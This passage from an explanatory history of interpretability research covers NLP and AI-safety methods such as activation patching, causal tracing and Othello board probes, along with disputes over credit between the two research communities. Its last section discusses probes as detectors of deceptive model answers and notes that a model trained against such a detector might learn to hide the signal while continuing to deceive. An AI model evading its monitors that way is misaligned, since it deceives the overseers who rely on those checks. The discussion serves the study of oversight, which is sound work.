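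Conmy and colleagues cite both Vig and Geiger. NLP researchers took up Conmy's method almost immediately, and at BlackboxNLP that December, Chintam, Beloch and colleagues compared it with causal mediation analysis.

### A probe for a board game

A probing result also moved back and forth between the two research communities. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They never showed it a board or told it the rules, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes on its activations to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the network's best layer, compared with about 25% on an untrained network.

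To find out whether the network used the board to choose its moves, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe classified a particular disc as the opposite colour, then let the network continue. They compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board in 1,000 test cases, half of which used positions that no legal game could reach.

| Positions | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
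|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a legal game | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Not reachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

The unreachable positions make this especially good evidence, because the network can't have memorised which moves usually follow them. The edit uses a probe's gradient to change the network's state, as Giulianelli and colleagues did in 2018. Its effect was much larger here, perhaps because the network's whole task depends on the board.

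Neel Nanda, who had helped write Anthropic's first article on circuits in language models, suspected that the network stored the board in a simpler form. He published his first results online in early 2023, then wrote them up for that year's BlackboxNLP with Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of by colour. With these labels, linear probes were more than 99% accurate.

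The reason is the same as in the toy network whose second coordinate stored the product of number and tense. Let a disc be +1 if it belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let the turn be +1 for black and −1 for white. The disc's colour, coded the same way as the turn, is the product of the two. A linear probe can read ownership but can't multiply it by the turn, so it does badly on colour even though the activations contain all the information it needs.

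Nanda and colleagues then edited the model's representation of the board by adding a vector to the activations, which reduced the average number of errors from about 2.7 to about 0.1. This edit worked roughly as well as the more complicated one by Li and colleagues. The intervention supported the earlier result, and the better choice of labels made both the probe and the edit simpler. It would be hard to assign either paper to just one of the two communities.

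### Old and new names

The table below matches earlier NLP terms with their later counterparts. The texts it lists are the earliest relevant ones in this history, but people may have used some terms earlier, especially in conversation or on forums.

| Earlier term and text | Later term and text | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect, Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Causal tracing, Meng and colleagues, 2022 | Citation and a shared author |
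| Direct and indirect effects, Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Path patching, Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Citation |
| Interchange intervention, Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020 | Activation patching, Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Resemblance; they cite Geiger's 2021 paper, but not for this |
| Causal abstraction, Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021 | Causal scrubbing, Redwood Research, 2022 | Resemblance; the team knew the earlier work |
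| Selecting heads by indirect effect, Vig and colleagues, 2020 | Automated circuit discovery, Conmy and colleagues, 2023 | Citation |
| Correcting a state with a probe, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2018 | Editing the board state, Li and colleagues, 2022 | A resemblance at least |
| Faithfulness of an explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020 | Faithfulness of a circuit, Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Same word with a narrower meaning, no citation |

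The last row could easily confuse someone who reads both literatures. A circuit can match the model's score without being faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, as the simpler indirect-object circuit shows.

#### Who introduced activation patching

Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Vig and Geiger with first using activation patching on neural networks, in two papers from 2020. They also report that Nanda's popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability attributed the technique to Meng and colleagues.

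Saphra and Wiegreffe are right about the operation itself. Vig and colleagues copied neuron values from one prompt into another two years before causal tracing, and Meng and colleagues said they were building on that work. Nanda's attribution makes sense if he meant to show readers where they had probably met the technique, but the paper he credited cites earlier work. But neither Vig nor Geiger used the name "activation patching". It appears without a source in the appendix of the indirect-object paper, which suggests that people at Redwood were already using it among themselves.

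#### The case for separate origins

The Circuits articles are good evidence that some of this work began separately from similar work in NLP. Olah and his colleagues studied image networks by looking at what individual neurons respond to and reading the weights that connect them. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he chose the word "mechanistic" to distinguish this from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classifier's decision. He wasn't responding to the arguments about probing in NLP. The series also included an intervention, in which the researchers wrote the weights for a set of curve-detecting neurons by hand and put them into the network in place of the learned ones.

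Both groups could also have taken their causal ideas from outside NLP. Vig and colleagues relied on Pearl's publicly available work on mediation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* traces the theory behind Geiger's work to a 2019 paper on causal models by Beckers and Halpern. Copying activations from another input is also a fairly obvious thing to try once a researcher can edit a network's activations.

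The documents show that AI safety researchers drew on NLP to develop path patching, though they could have developed such methods without it. Wang and colleagues took their idea of a circuit and much of their notation from Olah's group, but credited Vig with the starting point for path patching. They cite Vig, Geiger and Meng but not Pearl, so the causal part of their paper probably came to them through NLP.

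Causal scrubbing is harder to place. Its developers said they wanted something like the automatic tests that programmers run on software, and they drew on work by the Alignment Research Center, another AI safety organisation, about arguments that fall short of proof. Their recursive procedure is also new compared with Geiger's method. But they knew his papers before they wrote their own, and may have been influenced by them without deliberately borrowing. It seems most likely that they developed the details themselves in a setting where swapping activations to test a hypothesis was already familiar.

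Geiger himself later presented causal abstraction to AI safety researchers as a framework for their field in *Theories and Tools for Mechanistic Interpretability via Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, 2023), a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) then described activation patching, path patching, causal tracing and causal scrubbing in the same mathematical language. This description makes the methods easier to compare, but because it came after them, it is not evidence of where their inventors got the ideas.

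## What researchers in the two communities said about each other

By 2023, AI safety and NLP researchers were using many of the same methods on the same models, but they mostly published in different places and disagreed about how much of the newer work was new. *Mechanistic?*, which Saphra and Wiegreffe presented at BlackboxNLP in 2024, describes the split in detail. Both came from NLP, where Saphra had co-written *Pareto Probing* and Wiegreffe had co-written the reply to Jain and Wallace about attention. They thanked people from both groups for comments, including Belinkov, Nanda and Olah, so AI safety researchers had some chance to correct them. Most of the complaints they quote still come from NLP researchers.

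### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people used "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- The narrow technical meaning is research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that lead from its input to its output.
- The broad technical meaning is any research that describes a model's internals.
- The narrow cultural meaning is research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community.
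- The broad cultural meaning is all research on AI interpretability, especially the interpretability of language models.

These meanings give quite different results for some of the studies described earlier:

| Study | Narrow technical | Broad technical | Narrow cultural | Broad cultural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing translation networks (Belinkov and colleagues, 2018) | No | Yes | No | Yes |
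| Mediation analysis of gender bias (Vig and colleagues, 2020) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The indirect-object circuit (Wang and colleagues, 2022) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A behavioural test of negation (Kletz and colleagues, 2023) | No | No | No | Yes |

For the narrow cultural meaning of "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe classified a paper by whether its lead authors had entered the field through AI safety or had close ties to ACL's interpretability researchers. By this rule, copying activations between prompts counted as mechanistic interpretability in Wang's work but not in Vig's. Jacob Andreas, an NLP researcher, wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be mainly the "authors' social network".

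Even the technical meaning is disputed. Geiger, Mueller and others have argued for a stricter version, in which an explanation must cover the whole causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe say this would exclude the work on induction heads, because a full explanation would also cover how the model recognises a repeated pattern and how it then predicts the next word. But Nanda (2022), in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, listed induction heads as an example of an end-to-end circuit, so people who agree on the strict definition could still disagree about whether induction heads, one of the field's best-known results, meet it.

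Saphra and Wiegreffe also say that current work under the label rarely refers to causality. This is true of the work's vocabulary more than its experiments, since path patching and causal scrubbing are causal tests.

### How the newcomers described themselves

In two social-media posts in 2024, Olah explained why he chose the term "mechanistic interpretability". He recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject, and Olah wanted a name that would persuade such people to reconsider it. He added that the term had since come to cover a variety of other things.

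The name "mechanistic interpretability" was meant to distinguish the newcomers' work from saliency methods, which made sense in image recognition, where saliency was the dominant method. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, NLP researchers had borrowed saliency methods only occasionally. They mainly used probes and attention maps and analyzed neurons and the geometry of representations, so the name did little to distinguish the newcomers from them.

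Nanda's guide defines mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering a network from its learned weights to algorithms that people can understand, which he compared to recovering source code from a compiled program. But Saphra and Wiegreffe report that he avoided a strict technical criterion when distinguishing the field from other interpretability research. He wrote that it "feels distinct" and pointed to its "culture", its "research taste" and its way of judging evidence. In a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, he called it a "weird flavor of AI interpretability". His guide counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper by Meng and colleagues that had used it. That is hard to defend as a distinction between methods, though it makes some sense as a description of which researchers were talking to each other.

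Nanda also admitted that interpretability researchers had no clear consensus on standards of evidence. One entry in his guide shows why the older arguments about probing were still relevant. He wrote that features are useful for computing a model's output, and explained usefulness as mutual information between the feature and the correct output. In the earlier example of 100 sentences, tense would pass this test even though the toy network ignores it. Nanda was describing which features would benefit a model, not how to prove that it uses them, and he covers interventions elsewhere in the guide, but a newcomer could easily miss the difference.

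Bereska and Gavves (2024), in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, wrote that the field was distinguished mainly by its ambition to reverse engineer networks comprehensively and its strong motivation from AI safety. These differences are real, but they may not be apparent from the experiments alone.

The newcomers also had their own circle. *Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, summarised discussions among the company's own researchers, researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and DeepMind, and some independent researchers. Conjecture thanked Nanda, Olah and others for comments. It named no university NLP group among the participants, but it didn't claim its list was complete.

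#### Why they published on forums

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that some members of the AI safety community argued against publication because a better understanding of models might help people build more dangerous ones. They cite a 2023 forum post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability work.

One pseudonymous critic wrote in 2023 that Anthropic should connect its interpretability research to established subjects such as compressed sensing, the study of how to recover signals from few measurements. The critic thought academics who had spent years on these subjects would be more useful to Anthropic than people who posted on the forum LessWrong.

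Publishing on forums probably led each group to misjudge the other. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that safety researchers may have mistaken NLP researchers' absence from the forums for a lack of interest, when many of them didn't know about the discussions. Fear of speeding up AI progress explains why someone might not publish their own results, but it is no reason to leave out a citation to a paper that is already public.

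### Complaints about missing citations

The complaints became more frequent as the newcomers' work reached a wider audience. In 2023, Belinkov welcomed a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations, but wrote that it failed to engage with a large body of work from the previous five years. Shauli Ravfogel, who had developed INLP, wrote that, apart from the use of autoencoders, many of the claims in another publication had already appeared elsewhere, and that the failure to acknowledge earlier work was "not atypical". Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

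Some critics were more appreciative. Yoav Artzi said that one supposedly new ability of language models reminded him of an example from a 2014 paper, but granted that current models probably did it much better. Tim Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch the mechanistic interpretability community rediscover known geometric structures.

It's difficult to tell how common the problem was from a handful of posts that Saphra and Wiegreffe chose. The posts are short, and some are jokes. Belinkov and Ravfogel had developed some of the earlier methods, so they knew enough to spot an omission but also had an interest in the credit. Saphra and Wiegreffe offer better evidence when they observe that popular guides and tutorials on mechanistic interpretability often begin their reading on language models in 2021 or 2022. Someone who learned the field from such a guide would miss the control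 experiments, amnesic probing and the first experiments that swapped activations.

The replies were mostly conciliatory. One of the people behind causal scrubbing said the team had forgotten to cite Geiger. In 2023, Nanda said he was rewriting his study of "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data, to suit academic interests and language. He said this took a lot of effort, but he hoped it would make academics more interested in the field.

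Michael Saxon, one of the critics on the NLP side, complained that many people who studied language models did not engage with ACL papers. He partly blamed policies restricting preprints (papers posted online before or during review), which he said put early-career researchers at a disadvantage and drove them away from ACL. Those who wanted to publicise a result quickly had a reason to submit it elsewhere.

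### The panel at BlackboxNLP 2023

Belinkov wrote on social media that NLP researchers were interested in mechanistic interpretability. He pointed to BlackboxNLP and the ACL tracks, and asked researchers in that area to submit their work even if they disagreed with other approaches.

The workshop's organisers then invited mechanistic interpretability researchers to a panel in Singapore. BlackboxNLP's *Proceedings of the Sixth Workshop* (2023) lists it as an hour-long discussion at 5 p.m. on 7 December. The printed programme doesn't name the panellists. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the recording for a remark by Nanda, whose paper on the Othello network was presented that morning.

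According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the panel discussed the divide between the communities. Nanda conceded that mechanistic interpretability researchers had begun to publish at general machine-learning conferences but had not made the same effort with the NLP tracks and workshops that shared their aims and methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that ACL's preprint policy had discouraged these researchers, and that ACL changed the policy soon afterwards.

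Nanda's concession is more convincing than the NLP researchers' own complaints because he was a leading member of the group they were complaining about. But his concession was about venues, and it doesn't show that he accepted the stronger charge that his community's findings were old.

The invitation seems to have had little immediate effect. In slides for a talk about their paper, Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote that members of the mechanistic interpretability community "rarely attend" ACL conferences or BlackboxNLP, "despite outreach". They gave no attendance figures. The talk also included a show of hands for each community, which suggests they expected audience members to know which one they belonged to.

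### New workshops at machine-learning conferences

The two groups met more often at machine-learning conferences. In July 2024, ICML, one of the largest, hosted a one-day *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. ICML lists Fazl Barez, Lawrence Chan, Mor Geva, Kayo Yin, Neel Nanda and Max Tegmark as organisers, and Saphra and Wiegreffe also include Geiger. Geva and Geiger had both presented work at BlackboxNLP. Chan had co-written the forum post on whether to publish such research.

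The panel was mixed too. ICML (2024) lists Saphra, Geiger, Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, who had automated the search for circuits, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a research group known for open language models. The organisers invited papers on a list of topics, and would consider any other paper if its authors could argue convincingly that it advanced the field. Later that year, Geiger and Nanda shared a panel at a NeurIPS workshop on interventions in large models (NeurIPS, *Panel Discussion*, 2024).

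The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop moved to NeurIPS in 2025, and its description of the field became broader. In 2024, the organisers had defined mechanistic interpretability as reverse engineering the algorithms in a network, often by identifying circuits. The 2025 call, which Nanda signed for the organising committee, was open to any work that helps us understand networks through their internal states, which would have included Belinkov's 2018 probing study (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). The 2026 workshop was again at ICML, and its posters included work with linear probes.

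NLP researchers meanwhile began using the label "mechanistic interpretability", as Mueller and colleagues did in their survey's new subtitle. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to funding and student interest. They report that charities linked to effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, had given millions in research grants. They also quote Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who had asked people not yet in PhD programmes which area excited them most and said they overwhelmingly chose mechanistic interpretability. Nanda, more cheerful about the trend, wrote that he was glad the field was growing beyond effective altruism.

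Saphra and Wiegreffe worry that a shared name makes the field look more united than it is, since people who use it can still read different papers and repeat each other's experiments. They also warn that the newcomers' support may not last, because some safety researchers already doubt that interpretability will reduce the risks that drew them to it.

### Probes as detectors

Safety researchers have become more interested in probes. In his 2022 guide, Nanda described enumerative safety, the ambitious idea of understanding every feature in a model and checking the list for undesirable ones such as deception. In 2025, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become a convert to probes. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he described how his team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical work, which the team tests on tasks with current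 models.

Newer probes may resemble those of 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that they inherit the old criticisms, including the lack of causal evidence. But these criticisms matter less when a probe is used for detection than when it is used to support a claim about how a network works, such as that it uses grammatical number. A developer who wants to know which of a model's answers are deceptive only needs a signal that reliably accompanies deception.

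Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 100 are deceptive. A probe flags 90 of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 99 (1%) of the 9,900 honest ones. Human reviewers then read the 189 flagged answers, just under half of which are deceptive, instead of all 10,000. The probe saves them a lot of work even if the direction it reads has no effect on what the model writes.

Control experiments are still necessary. If all the deceptive examples in the probe's training data came from prompts that told the model to lie, the probe may have learned to detect that instruction rather than deception. It would then score well on similar prompts but miss a model that lied without being told to. The test examples have to differ from the training examples in the ways that real deception might.

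The causal question matters when the data change. In the toy network's 100 sentences, someone who looked only at tense could predict the pronoun correctly 90% of the time. If singular and plural subjects became equally common within each tense, the same rule would be right only half the time. A detector based on the number coordinate would still be right every time, because that coordinate determines the output. An intervention can distinguish the two coordinates before the data change, whereas accuracy on the original sentences can only suggest which is better.

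It also returns if developers train the model against the detector. A model penalised whenever the probe fires may learn to avoid the signal and go on deceiving. The letter *c* survived a similar penalty in the experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. If deception depends on the direction that the probe reads, suppressing the signal is more likely to change the behaviour too. Even then, the model might learn another route to the same answer, like the one through GPT-2's backup heads.

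A developer might try to prevent deception by removing the probe's direction from the model's activations. This works only if the model uses that direction, so the developer needs the kind of evidence used in amnesic probing, including a comparison with random directions. Even if the edit fails this test, the probe can still be good at detecting deception.
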